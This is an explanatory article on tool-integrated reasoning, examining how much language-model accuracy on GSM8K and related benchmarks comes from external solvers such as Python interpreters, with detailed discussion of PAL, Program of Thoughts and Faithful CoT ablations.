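# Tool-integrated reasoning: how far language-model accuracy depends on external deterministic solvers

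## Background on language models, solvers and GSM8K

In tool-integrated reasoning, a language model answers questions by calling external tools, mainly code interpreters, and using what they return. In the simplest version, the model reads a question in English and writes a short program, a Python interpreter runs it, and the result is the answer. Researchers took up the method in 2022 and 2023, when language models could often lay out the steps of a school maths problem but got the arithmetic wrong. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives this as its reason for having a model write Python and leaving the solving to the interpreter.

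### Why a correct set-up can end in a wrong sum

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a short run of digits. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, appends one to the text, and repeats. It has no separate step for addition, so it produces the token after "147 + 255 =" the same way it produces the next word in a sentence.

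Language models write numbers from left to right, which suits addition badly because carries move from right to left. In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12 and carry 1 to the tens, which then add up to 10 and carry 1 to the hundreds, making the first digit of the answer 4 instead of 3. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models that write one digit per token. They trained simple classifiers to read digits off the models' internal activity and found little trace of the last digit when the models wrote the first. They hypothesize that the models look ahead by only one column. In 147 + 255, that column adds up to 9, which produces a carry only if the units do, so the models would have to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

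The errors did cluster on sums of this kind. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a one-column lookahead should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Without a solved example in the prompt, Gemma got it right 97.1% of the time and Mistral 94.6%. The fit is a little looser than it looks, because the calculation gives all 19 possible column totals equal weight, although 9 is the most common. Weighting the totals by how often they occur lowers the prediction to about 95%.

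Much larger models make similar mistakes on longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers and write only the answer, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that worked without a tool, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Two mistakes, lining the numbers up a few places out and getting a carry wrong where a column adds up to 9 or 10, account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The misalignments seem related to tokens, since GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three and does better when the length of the numbers is a multiple of three. The carry errors look more like independent random errors. If the chance of getting one borderline carry wrong is *p*, the chance of getting *n* of them right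 is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a model that is right 99 times in 100 on each carry would get fifteen in a row right only 86% of the time.

Newer models can do more of this work themselves if they generate more text. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested models on elementary number tasks. GPT-5.4's score fell from 76.6% to 40.2% when the numbers got longer. On the longer numbers, Gemini 3 scored 63.4% with minimal reasoning and 85.0% with extended reasoning, which used about 21 times as many tokens per question.

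A Python interpreter doesn't have these problems. It reads 147 + 255 as two integers and an operation, and applies a fixed procedure that works for integers of any practical length. Python's decimal fractions pick up tiny rounding errors, but they are the same every time. When Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, accuracy no longer collapsed with length. The remaining errors occurred when the model did not call the tool or miscopied its result.

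### Direct answering and chain of thought

Many experiments on this subject use few-shot prompting. The researcher puts a few solved examples before the new question, and the model continues the pattern without further training. The format of the examples largely determines the format of the output.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) compares two ways of prompting a model to solve the same word problem. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more, and the model must say how many it has now. Each prompt includes a solved example about a man with 5 tennis balls who buys two cans of 3. In direct answering, the example gives only its answer, 11, and the model likewise gives only an answer for the apples, 27, which is wrong. In the other prompt, the example includes a chain of thought, the written steps that lead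 to the answer. It explains that two cans make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9.

Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. The usual alternative is to draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can get a different solution each time. Greedy decoding makes a model's output more or less repeatable but not necessarily reliable, since a model that wrongly answers 27 will most likely give the same wrong answer again.

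### GSM8K

The standard test for these methods has been GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released it at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Freelance contractors wrote the first thousand problems and solutions, and the data-labelling company Surge AI helped produce the rest. The writers could start from suggestions generated by GPT-3 or invent their own problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps, nearly all of them basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. Other workers then solved the problems again, and the team fixed or dropped those where the answers disagreed. In a later check of a smaller sample, the answers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems, which Cobbe and colleagues take as the share that is broken or ambiguous.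 GSM8K no longer separates the leading models, which according to Ni all score above 95%.

GSM8K scoring depends only on the final number. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) reprints one solution, in which Natalia sells 48/2 = 24 clips in May and 48 + 24 = 72 altogether. The solution ends with a marker followed by 72. A model that answers 72 is marked correct, whatever its reasoning. Some correct answers therefore rest on bad reasoning, though perhaps not many. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct solutions by LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and found two that had reached the right number by coincidence.

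In the same Natalia solution, each calculation has an annotation next to it in double angle brackets, such as `<<48/2=24>>`. Cobbe and colleagues added these to the contractors' solutions using a mixture of fixed rules and a fine-tuned language model. During training, the annotations were ordinary text. At test time, whenever the model wrote an opening bracket, an expression and an equals sign, a calculator evaluated the expression in Python and overwrote the model's next tokens with the result. If Python returned an error, the model continued without the calculator. The first published scores on GSM8K therefore came from a language model with a small solver attached, and are not strictly a measure of unaided models.

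The calculator eliminated most arithmetic errors but no other kind. In one test problem, Bob spends $27,000 on books for three schools, at $500 per hundred books, and the question is how many books each school can get. The answer is 1,800. A fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters divided 27,000 by 500 to get 54, then divided 54 by 3 and answered 18. Both divisions are correct, but the model did not account for each $500 buying a hundred books, and a calculator cannot correct that error.

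Wei and colleagues also read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA. In 46% of them, the chain of thought was almost correct, with a slip such as a miscalculation, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of meaning or coherence. At least for LaMDA, even a perfect calculator could have fixed only some of the almost-correct solutions.

Writing out the steps made a much larger difference. Cobbe and colleagues' model scored 20.6% on GSM8K when trained to write out the steps and 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. For Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, Gao and colleagues list 19.7% with direct answering and 65.6% with chain of thought. To find out which part of the written steps helps, Wei and colleagues had the model write only an equation before its answer. This did little on GSM8K, although it helped on problems of one or two steps. They also had it write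 a row of dots as long as the equation, which allowed the same extra computation, and it did about as well as with direct answering. They conclude that GSM8K problems were too hard for the models of the time to turn into an equation without first using some ordinary language. This matters when a model is asked to write a program, because that also requires translating the text into a formal language.

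### Solvers and checkers

A *deterministic solver* is a program outside the language model that always returns the same output for the same input. Python is the usual one for arithmetic. *Logic-LM* (2023) uses others, including logic programming engines, which derive conclusions from stated facts and rules. Using a solver involves two stages. In *translation*, the language model turns the question into a program or a set of formal statements, such as `23 - 20 + 6` for the apples. In *execution*, the solver normally runs the program and returns 9. In *in-model execution*, the language model instead predicts the program's output, which brings back all the difficulties with carries and columns.

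Only the execution of a translation is mechanical. The answer of 18 books for Bob came from a bad translation, and a solver would have computed it without reporting an error. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems whose reference answers come from running formal translations, used two models to translate independently, then added audits and a review by human experts. It still does not guarantee that every translation matches its text, because two translators can misread a sentence in the same way.

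A solver is also different from a checker, which judges a proposed answer but doesn't find one. A solver given the apple problem in formal notation returns 9, while a checker given the proposed answer 27 reports only that it is wrong. The proof checkers that mathematicians use work this way, confirming that each step of a finished proof follows from the ones before.

Some checkers are fallible, such as the "verifiers" of Cobbe and colleagues, which were language models trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each test problem, the team sampled 100 solutions and kept the one with the highest score. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. Accuracy began to fall beyond about 400 samples, probably because so large a pool was likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scored too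 highly.

If an experimenter takes away a checker, the model still has an answer, but it is unchecked. Without a solver, the model has only a program and must supply the answer by in-model execution or some other route.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers brought in solvers to improve accuracy and to address a problem with explanations. A chain of thought reads like an account of how the model got its answer, but it may not be one. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the answer. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful.

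*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about Lego sets in which the chain of thought works towards $200, but the model answers 0. The written reasoning did not produce that answer, and a reader can see the mismatch. If the model had answered $200, the text would have looked sensible, but a reader could not have told from it whether the steps had led to the answer or only come before it.

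There is some evidence that the steps usually contribute to the answer. When Wei and colleagues had the model give its answer before its reasoning, accuracy was about the same as with direct answering, so the benefit depends on the steps coming first. However, this result is an average, and it does not show that the steps contributed in any particular case.

With a solver the link between the last two stages is no longer in doubt, because the answer is whatever the program returns. This does not make the answer right. Bob's two divisions, written as a program and run, would be a faithful account of where 18 came from. (Some authors also call a translation "faithful" when it matches the meaning of the question. That is a different property, and a program can have either one without the other.)

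In Lyu and colleagues' method, a model writes a program and a solver runs it. They reported that accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points when they removed the solver. This drop could mean that most of the system's accuracy came from the solver. It could also mean that the model wrote a good program but then had to work out the result itself, a task it does badly and would not have had to do with the solver in place. The result therefore leaves open how much of such a system's accuracy is due to the model and how much to the solver.

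## Translating a word problem into a program

The programs in Lyu and colleagues' Faithful CoT method contain a good deal of English as well as code, so they show in fair detail what the model has to work out before the solver can start.

### From question to program

Lyu and colleagues put eight solved examples before each GSM8K question. Each example ends with a line of code that assigns a variable to `answer`. The examples omit the number itself because Python will compute it, although an example formally consists of a question, a reasoning chain and an answer, as in ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

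The reasoning chain alternates between English comments and lines of Python. The comments break the question into numbered subquestions. After each subquestion, the model notes in brackets which earlier subquestions it depends on, and these notes form a dependency graph. The brackets also contain the support for the answer, which is usually a few words copied from the question but can be outside knowledge, such as the number of days in a week. A line of Python then answers the subquestion.

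Take a problem about shingling a house. Royce needs 40 minutes more than double Rob's time, Rob needs 2 hours, and the question is how many minutes Royce needs. In this format, the translation would look roughly like this:

```python
# 1. How many hours does Rob take? (independent, support: ["Rob takes 2 hours"])
rob_hours = 2
# 2. How many minutes make an hour? (independent, support: ["External knowledge: 60"])
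minutes_per_hour = 60
# 3. How many minutes does Rob take? (depends on 1 and 2, support: [])
rob_minutes = rob_hours * minutes_per_hour
# 4. How many minutes does Royce take? (depends on 3, support: ["40 minutes more than double Rob"])
royce_minutes = 2 * rob_minutes + 40
# 5. Final answer (depends on 4, support: [])
answer = royce_minutes
```

Python skips the lines that begin with `#`. It sets `rob_minutes` to 2 × 60 = 120 and `royce_minutes` to 2 × 120 + 40 = 280, so the answer is 280. The model wrote neither 120 nor 280. Because the question mixes hours with minutes, the model had to write code that multiplies Rob's hours by 60, then doubles the result before adding the 40.

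A plain chain of thought has to do all this and the arithmetic as well. An easy mistake is to ignore the units, double the 2, add 40 and answer 44. A program can contain the same mistake, since Python would run `2 * rob_hours + 40` without an error, but having the unit in the variable's name probably makes the mistake easier to avoid and certainly makes it easier to spot.

Lyu and colleagues report a model's error with units. Claire makes a 3-egg omelette every morning, and the question is how many dozens of eggs she eats in 4 weeks. With chain of thought, the model correctly calculated that she eats 3 × 7 = 21 eggs a week and 4 × 21 = 84 in four weeks, but it answered 84 without converting eggs to dozens. With direct answering, it gave 12. With Faithful CoT, its first subquestion was how many eggs are in a dozen, and its program divided 84 by 12 to get the right answer, 7.

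The improvement came entirely from translating the problem into a program. Python's reliable arithmetic made no difference, because the chain of thought contained no arithmetic errors. This is a single example that the team chose to illustrate its method, but it shows that a program can help for reasons unrelated to running it.

### Other solvers for other tasks

The same division into translation and execution works for questions with little or no arithmetic, if the formal language and solver suit the task. Lyu and colleagues tested it on three such kinds of task.

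Some factual questions can be translated into Datalog, a language for stating facts and rules. To work out whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes subquestions about the density of each and answers from memory that a pear's is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre and water's about 1. It restates both answers in Datalog and adds a rule that the answer is yes only if the pear is denser. A Datalog interpreter applies the rule and returns no. A school maths problem states most of the facts needed, but here the densities come from the model, and the interpreter cannot check them.

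For commands to a household robot, the model writes only a goal. In one example, a user has spilled a coke and wants the robot to throw it away and bring something to clean with. The model writes in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) that the coke should be in the trash and a sponge should be with the user. A planner, a program that works out how to reach a stated goal, then returns eight actions, from finding the coke to putting down the sponge. The planner does more of the reasoning than Python does in the shingling problem, where the model has already laid out every step. The model still has to interpret the English, for instance by taking "something to clean with" to mean a sponge.

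CLUTRR, a set of short stories about families, needs a different kind of solver. In one story, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent arrives later. The model writes that Vincent is Dorothy's son and that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter, with the supporting sentence for each. A small inference engine then applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson, and concludes that Vincent is Gabrielle's grandson. The engine can apply such rules repeatedly, which matters because the test stories involve up to ten relations, while the examples in the prompt involve only two or three.

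The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) contrasts Faithful CoT, which uses a separate language for each task, with two other methods from 2023 that use one general formulation for all tasks. SatLM turns each problem into a set of constraints and uses a solver to check whether they can all be satisfied at once. LINC uses first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some".

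### PAL and Program of Thoughts

Two other teams had published similar methods in November 2022, about two months before Faithful CoT. In both methods, a language model writes Python and an interpreter runs it, but neither asks the model for dependency notes or supporting quotations.

PAL, from Gao and colleagues, is the most minimal of the three methods on maths problems. Each example in its prompt is a question followed by a program, without the answer. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores the amounts in variables such as `money_initial` and `bagel_cost`, multiplies to get the money spent, and subtracts to get the money left. PAL's general form mixes English comments with the code, but the team found that comments did not help on maths problems and kept only the meaningful variable names. The team ran each program once, after the model had finished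 writing it, but noted that the model could also run part of a program, read the result and write the next part.

PAL also works on tasks where little of the difficulty is mathematical. One question lists items including a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower and some fridges, and asks for the number of vegetables. As part of translating the question into a program, the model picks out the vegetables and lists them with their quantities. Python then adds up the quantities.

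*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) makes more use of Python. Its programs can call SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In one example, the unknown is an interest rate that satisfies a cubic equation. The model names the unknown, builds the equation from named quantities and passes it to SymPy to solve, so the model only has to set up the equation correctly. Programs can also contain loops, which take only a few lines however many times they repeat. Without a loop, the model would have to write out every repetition and could make a mistake in each one.

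Chen and colleagues also tested a version with no solved examples, only an instruction to write a program. The model tended to reason in comments instead of code, so the team made it less likely to produce the `#` sign that starts a Python comment. With this adjustment, Codex scored 57.0% on GSM8K. They compare this with a chain-of-thought score of 40.5%, also without examples, but that score comes from GPT-3, so part of the gap may be due to the difference in models.

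For AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, Chen and colleagues added a step after the program. One program calculates that two trains will meet after 2.05 hours, counted from 11 AM, but the answer options are clock times. The language model therefore receives the 2.05 and finishes the problem by chain of thought, which should lead it to 1:03 PM. This makes the method more flexible, but the final answer comes from the language model again, so the method loses the property that Lyu and colleagues wanted.

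### Accuracy on GSM8K and nine other datasets

All three teams ran their main experiments on the same version of Codex, code-davinci-002. With greedy decoding, Lyu and colleagues report 72.3% on GSM8K for Faithful CoT, 63.3% for chain of thought and 19.6% for direct answering. Writing out the steps in English therefore adds 43.7 points over direct answering, and replacing the English steps with a program and a solver adds another 9.0.

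The other two methods scored almost the same, with PAL at 72.0% and Program of Thoughts at 71.6%. Chain of thought scored 65.6% and 63.1% in the respective experiments. The three methods' scores are within a point of each other, even though their prompts contain very different amounts of English, from PAL's bare code to Lyu and colleagues' annotated subquestions. On GSM8K at least, the annotations seem to add little accuracy.

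Faithful CoT did better than chain of thought on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was StrategyQA, a set of factual questions. The table gives the average gain in each domain as a percentage of the chain-of-thought score.

| Domain | Datasets | Formal language | Relative gain over chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | GSM8K, SVAMP, MultiArith, ASDiv, AQuA | Python | 6.3% |
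| Robot planning | SayCan | PDDL | 3.4% |
| Multi-step factual questions | StrategyQA, Date Understanding, Sports Understanding | Datalog or Python | 5.5% |
| Family relations | CLUTRR | Relation rules | 21.4% |

These figures are relative gains from the published version. A February 2023 preprint gives average gains of 4.4, 1.9, 4.0 and 18.1, which look smaller mostly because they are in percentage points. On CLUTRR, the family-relations benchmark, Faithful CoT scored 58.9% in both versions, but the chain-of-thought baseline changed. It scored 40.8% in the preprint, while the published relative gain of 21.4% implies a score of about 48.5%. Faithful CoT's advantage on CLUTRR is therefore closer to 10 points than to 18.

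The averages also combine very different results. In the preprint, whose scores are otherwise close to the published ones, the method raised accuracy on Date Understanding from 59.9% to 80.8% but made little difference on Sports Understanding, where chain of thought already scored 97.9%. Averaging these results with the loss on StrategyQA gives a moderate gain that isn't typical of any of the three datasets.

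The AQuA results show that the details of the translation can matter. Both teams list 45.3% for chain of thought, but Faithful CoT reached 47.2% in the preprint and Program of Thoughts reached 54.1%. SymPy and the extra reasoning step may explain the difference, although Chen and colleagues also chose their examples by testing them on a small validation set.

The advantage of programs shrinks when the model samples many solutions to each problem and takes the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. With 40 samples, chain of thought rose to 78.0% on GSM8K, compared with 80.4% for PAL and 80.0% for Program of Thoughts. If a model's errors are more or less random, its wrong answers will differ from one another while its right ones agree, so voting can remove some of the errors that Python would have prevented. However, this requires generating 40 solutions instead of one.

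### Choice of examples

A few-shot prompt contains only a handful of examples, so a good score could come from a lucky selection. Lyu and colleagues wrote 20 examples, drew five random sets from them and compared these with the original set. In the preprint, accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 68.5% to 72.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Even the worst set scored more than 5 points above chain of thought. On SayCan, the robot planning dataset, scores ranged from 85.4% to 90.3%, while chain of thought scored 87.4%, so the small gain could easily depend on the examples.

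Gao and colleagues ran a weaker test, changing only the order of the examples. Over three orders, the standard deviation of PAL's scores on GSM8K was 0.16 points, compared with 1.10 for chain of thought. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of examples. With two in the prompt, GSM8K scores differed by as much as 7 points between random selections, and the results became steadier as they added more. The choice of examples seems to matter little once there are several in a consistent format, but changing the format can matter far more.

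### Comments and variable names

Lyu and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one at a time to find out which ones affect accuracy. On GSM8K, removing every comment left accuracy at 72.8%, half a point higher than with the full prompt, a difference well within the variation between sets of examples. Comments also made little difference on Date Understanding and SayCan. On CLUTRR, removing them cut accuracy from 58.9% to 9.3%. Restoring only the opening comment, stating that the code will answer a series of subquestions, raised accuracy by 31.3 points. Removing only the bracketed notes also lowered accuracy on CLUTRR.

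One likely reason is that the CLUTRR notation is unfamiliar. Codex's training data contained enormous amounts of Python but presumably very little code that joins family relations with an `@` sign. The comments also matter more in CLUTRR because they pick out the relevant sentences of the story and put the people in order. Without them, the model has to go straight from the story to a chain of relations.

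Even without comments, the program contains English in names such as `trees_begin` and `trees_today`, so the GSM8K result does not show that English is unnecessary for maths problems. Gao and colleagues tested whether the names matter by replacing those in their prompt with single letters, so that Olivia's bagels became `b = 5` and their price `c = 3`. They also tried single letters with a comment explaining each one, and single-expression programs. Chen and colleagues ran similar tests. The scores below are percentages for maths word problems.

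| What the model writes | PAL | Program of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Several lines with meaningful names | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| Several lines with single letters and comments | 69.0 | – |
| Several lines with single letters only | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| One expression or equation | 47.8 | 45.8 |

Renaming a variable throughout a program never changes the result, so the whole loss of about 12 points must come from the model writing worse programs. With single-letter names, PAL scored lower than chain of thought, which got 63.1% in the same comparison, so having Python do all the arithmetic did not make up for the worse programs.

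Gao and colleagues suggest that Codex does better with meaningful names because most of the code it was trained on has them. That may be part of the explanation, but adding comments restored 10 of the 12.8 lost points even though the variables were still single letters. Accuracy mostly seems to depend on whether each quantity is described somewhere in the text. A model that has written `c = 3` instead of `bagel_cost = 3` can't identify the price from that line alone, so it has to work out again from the question what the 3 was.

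The results for single expressions fit this explanation. The shingling problem can be written as `2 * 2 * 60 + 40`, which is correct and easy for Python to evaluate. But to write it, the model must work out the whole calculation without describing any intermediate quantity, and nothing in the finished line shows which 2 is Rob's hours and which is the doubling. Single expressions scored 47.8%, far below chain of thought but far above the 19.7% that Gao and colleagues list for direct answering. They therefore overstate the drop when they describe it as a fall to the level of direct answering.

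Accuracy fell much less on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems. Chen and colleagues' score dropped from 85.2% to 83.8% with single-letter variable names and to 81.9% with a single equation. They attribute the larger loss on GSM8K to its more complex questions, which involve more variables.

Translation is still a language task, although its output is code. A program with descriptive variable names works partly as a chain of thought, because it records in words what each number means before the model uses it. This helps explain why models that could not turn a GSM8K problem into an equation in one step could often turn it into a program of six or seven lines.

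Later work supports this. *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving* (2023) compares three kinds of program on GSM8K, SVAMP and MathQA. Programs with descriptive variable names often did best, followed by programs with explanatory comments, and programs with neither did worst. Python also worked better than the Wolfram Language. The Wolfram Language can handle school mathematics, so the difference probably has more to do with how well the models could write each language.

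What a model can translate depends on complexity as well as familiarity. In *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models from Meta's open LLaMA family on worked solutions in code. They grouped the solutions by complexity, using measures such as nesting depth and number of branches, and trained on 1,700 from each group. The models learned best from solutions of medium complexity. The simplest solutions were mostly flat text, and the most complex seem to have been too hard to learn from, though the differences were small for the largest model. Bi and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter model learned more from code than from solutions in plain English. That comparison does not isolate the effect of using code as a format, because an interpreter ran the code and nothing equivalent checked or completed the English.

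Names also affect how models read programs. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested models on code with disguised variable and function names but unchanged structure. The models did worse at summarizing what the code was for and at predicting its output, although the output does not depend on the names. Language models evidently use names to infer what a program does, even when the rest of the code contains everything they need.

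Language models rely less on names in some tasks. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes a test in which models had to identify a variable's type, such as a number or a piece of text, from code that already contained enough evidence to determine it. Changing the variable's name had small and inconsistent effects. The only statistically significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini did 5.4 points better with a confusing name than with an anonymous one. In a program written for a word problem, however, the line `c = 3` contains no evidence about whether the 3 is a price or a number of bagels. That information is in the English question, and the program contains it only if the model includes it in a name or a comment.

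## What happens on GSM8K when the solver is removed

A program with descriptive names records what each quantity in a problem means, but not its value. The missing values don't matter as long as Python runs the program. Lyu and colleagues removed Python in a no-solver ablation, an experiment that keeps the program-style reasoning but makes the language model state the result itself.

### The experiment

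The ablation kept the prompt's solved examples, with the same subquestions, notes and lines of Python, but added a line stating the final answer to the end of each one. One example asks how many trees some workers planted if a grove had 15 before and 21 after. In the full method, the example ends with `answer = trees_today`. In the ablation, it has one more line, "Answer: 6". Given a new question, Codex follows the pattern and writes a program followed immediately by a number. The team scored the number without running the program.

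Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.3% to 21.5% when the solver was removed, a loss of 50.8 points, or about 670 of the 1,319 test questions. Codex scored 19.6% with direct answering and 63.3% with chain of thought. Without the solver, writing an entire program before answering scored only 1.9 points higher than direct answering, a difference that could be due to chance.

The programs were probably about as good as before, because Codex wrote them from almost the same prompt. If so, roughly 72% of them would have given the right answer in Python, and Codex worked out the correct answer for only about three in ten of those. This estimate is rough because the added answer lines may have changed the programs a little, and Codex may have guessed some answers correctly after writing a faulty program. Running the ablation's own programs in Python would give the exact figure.

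### Missing intermediate values

A problem from Gao and colleagues shows what goes wrong without the solver. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many loaves does it have left? The table shows a short program for this problem next to a chain of thought that follows the same steps.

| Line of the program | Value in Python | Chain of thought |
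|---|---|---|
| `loaves = 200` | 200 | The bakery started with 200 loaves. |
| `sold = 93 + 39` | 132 | It sold 93 + 39 = 132. |
| `unsold = loaves - sold` | 68 | That left 200 − 132 = 68. |
| `answer = unsold + 6` | 74 | With the 6 returned, it had 68 + 6 = 74. |

The values in the middle column exist only in Python's memory. The program contains 200, 93, 39 and 6, but not 132 or 68, so without Python, a model that has just written it has to compute 200 − (93 + 39) + 6 in a single step to write 74. In the chain of thought, the model does one small calculation at a time. Once it has written 132, it can use that number in the next sentence.

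In principle, a model could compute 132 internally while writing the second line of the program and use it later without writing it down. But nothing in the prompt encourages this, and the score of 21.5% suggests that Codex rarely did this.

The same difficulty may help explain why Wei and colleagues found so little gain on GSM8K when models wrote only an equation before answering. They attributed this to the difficulty of turning a question into an equation, but a model that has written an equation, like one that has written a program, still has to do all the arithmetic. Codex scored 47.8% when it wrote a single expression and Python evaluated it, so it could turn nearly half of the GSM8K problems directly into an expression. Wei and colleagues tested other models, for which writing the equation may have been the harder part, but at least some of those models' wrong answers probably came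 from evaluating a correct equation incorrectly.

### PAL without its interpreter

Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on PAL. To find out whether its advantage came from the Python-style prompt or from the interpreter, they had Codex work out the program's output itself, without an interpreter. In one of their examples, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each of his parents. The program adds up the toys and returns `result`, and a final line gives `ans = 9`.

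Codex scored 23.2% this way, compared with 72.0% when Python ran the programs. Direct answering scored 19.7%, so writing the program first was worth 3.5 points. (The main text of the paper puts this at 4.5, but its own table gives 3.5.)

The two experiments produced closely matching results, even though PAL's prompt contains far less English than the one Lyu and colleagues used. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the prompt's exact wording, but it could depend on the model, since both teams used the same version of Codex.

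Codex could carry out most plans if it wrote down the values as it went, but it could not carry out a whole plan without writing them down. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, it scored 65.6% with chain of thought, doing every sum itself. Their conclusion that language models can be excellent at planning a solution but are "still incapable of executing" their plans is therefore too strong. Later experiments have directly tested whether models can execute plans when they write down the values, by letting them trace a program line by line.

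### What the 50.8 points and the 9.0 points measure

Accuracy falls by 50.8 points when the model loses Python but still has to reason in the form of a program and answer immediately. Replacing ordinary chain of thought, which is written in English steps, with a program and an interpreter raises accuracy by 9.0 points.

The two figures are related by simple arithmetic:

72.3 − 21.5 = (72.3 − 63.3) + (63.3 − 21.5)

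50.8 = 9.0 + 41.8

The solver cannot account for the 41.8-point gap, because neither method uses one. The gap is the difference in accuracy between writing out steps with their values and writing a program without them. The model would therefore recover more than four fifths of the loss by going back to chain of thought. These are net figures, because the two methods may not solve the same questions.

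The 50.8-point figure overstates what a developer would gain by connecting a model to Python if the model already uses chain of thought. Codex scored 63.3% with chain of thought and 72.3% with Python, a gain of 9.0 points. The 9.0-point figure can also mislead, though in a less common situation. If an application relies on programs and its interpreter stops working, accuracy will fall to about 21.5% until somebody changes the prompt.

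The solver's share of the accuracy can't be calculated by dividing the 50.8-point loss by the original 72.3%, because shares calculated this way can add up to well over 100%. Lyu and colleagues also kept Python but replaced the language model with code-davinci-001, an earlier version of Codex. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 26.5%, a loss of 45.1 points. Division would therefore attribute 70% of the accuracy to the solver and another 63% to the better language model.

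The model first translates the question into a program, which is then executed, and both steps have to succeed. If *t* is the share of questions for which the model writes a correct program, and *e* is the share of those programs that produce a correct answer, accuracy is roughly *t* × *e*. With Python, *e* is 1, so accuracy equals *t*. Without the solver, *t* presumably stays near 0.72 while *e* falls to about 0.3. Replacing the language model mainly lowers *t*. Because the two factors multiply, there is no natural way to say what percentage of the accuracy is due to the solver.

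A third comparison adds a solver to chain of thought rather than removing one from a program. Gao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an external calculator did the arithmetic in the written steps. The calculator raised accuracy on GSM8K by only 2.3 points for Codex and 1.7 points for PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model. With Codex, PAL beat chain of thought by 6.4 points.

The calculator helped little because chain of thought had already reduced each problem to small sums, which the models mostly got right. About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. The comparison suggests that accurate arithmetic accounts for only about a third of PAL's advantage, but this estimate is rough because the calculator result comes from a separate experiment.

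Most of the advantage probably came from setting up more problems correctly. In Gao and colleagues' chain-of-thought output for the bakery problem, the model correctly calculated that 93 + 39 = 132 but then made a set-up error by subtracting the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them.

### Date Understanding, CLUTRR and SayCan

Lyu and colleagues repeated the ablation on one dataset from each of their other domains. Their February 2023 preprint has scores for all the methods, shown here as percentages. Its GSM8K scores differ slightly from those in the published version.

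| Dataset | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Program without solver | Program with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 63.1 | 21.4 | 71.6 |
| Date Understanding | 49.0 | 59.9 | 57.9 | 80.8 |
| CLUTRR | 41.1 | 40.8 | 39.5 | 58.9 |
| SayCan | 85.8 | 87.4 | 90.3 | 87.4 |

On Date Understanding, removing the solver lowered accuracy by 22.9 points, and the full method beat chain of thought by 20.9 points. On CLUTRR, the family-relations benchmark, the figures were 19.4 and 18.1. The two comparisons give similar results on these datasets, although for CLUTRR this depends on the preprint's low chain-of-thought score, which was no better than that for direct answering. GSM8K is unusual because chain of thought is such a good substitute for the solver.

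Of the three datasets with a large loss, Date Understanding is also the only one where an unexecuted program clearly helped, with a score 8.9 points above direct answering. A typical question gives yesterday's date as April 30, 2021, and asks for tomorrow's. Much of the difficulty is noticing that tomorrow is two days after yesterday. Once the program states this, the model may need only one short step to reach May 2, whereas a GSM8K program usually leaves several calculations to do.

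The published paper is inconsistent about these three datasets. Its text gives changes of −22.9 points for Date Understanding, −19.4 for CLUTRR and +2.9 for SayCan, which match the preprint's table but not the one in the published appendix. The team probably updated the table but not the text. The GSM8K loss of 50.8 points, however, matches the published scores, while the preprint's table gives 50.2. The discrepancies do not affect the main result, but the changes on the other datasets are less certain than the one on GSM8K.

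The exception is SayCan, the robot planning dataset, where accuracy rose slightly without the solver. The 2.9-point rise is weak evidence because it amounts to only three of the test set's 103 questions. The preprint's main results also list the full method at 89.3% instead of 87.4%, which would reduce the difference to one question.

Removing the planner did no visible harm. One of two possible reasons Lyu and colleagues offer is that SayCan is easy and repetitive. The robot has three basic actions (finding, picking up and putting down), and every version of the prompt scored around 90%. Even direct answering reached 85.8%, which left little for a planner to improve.

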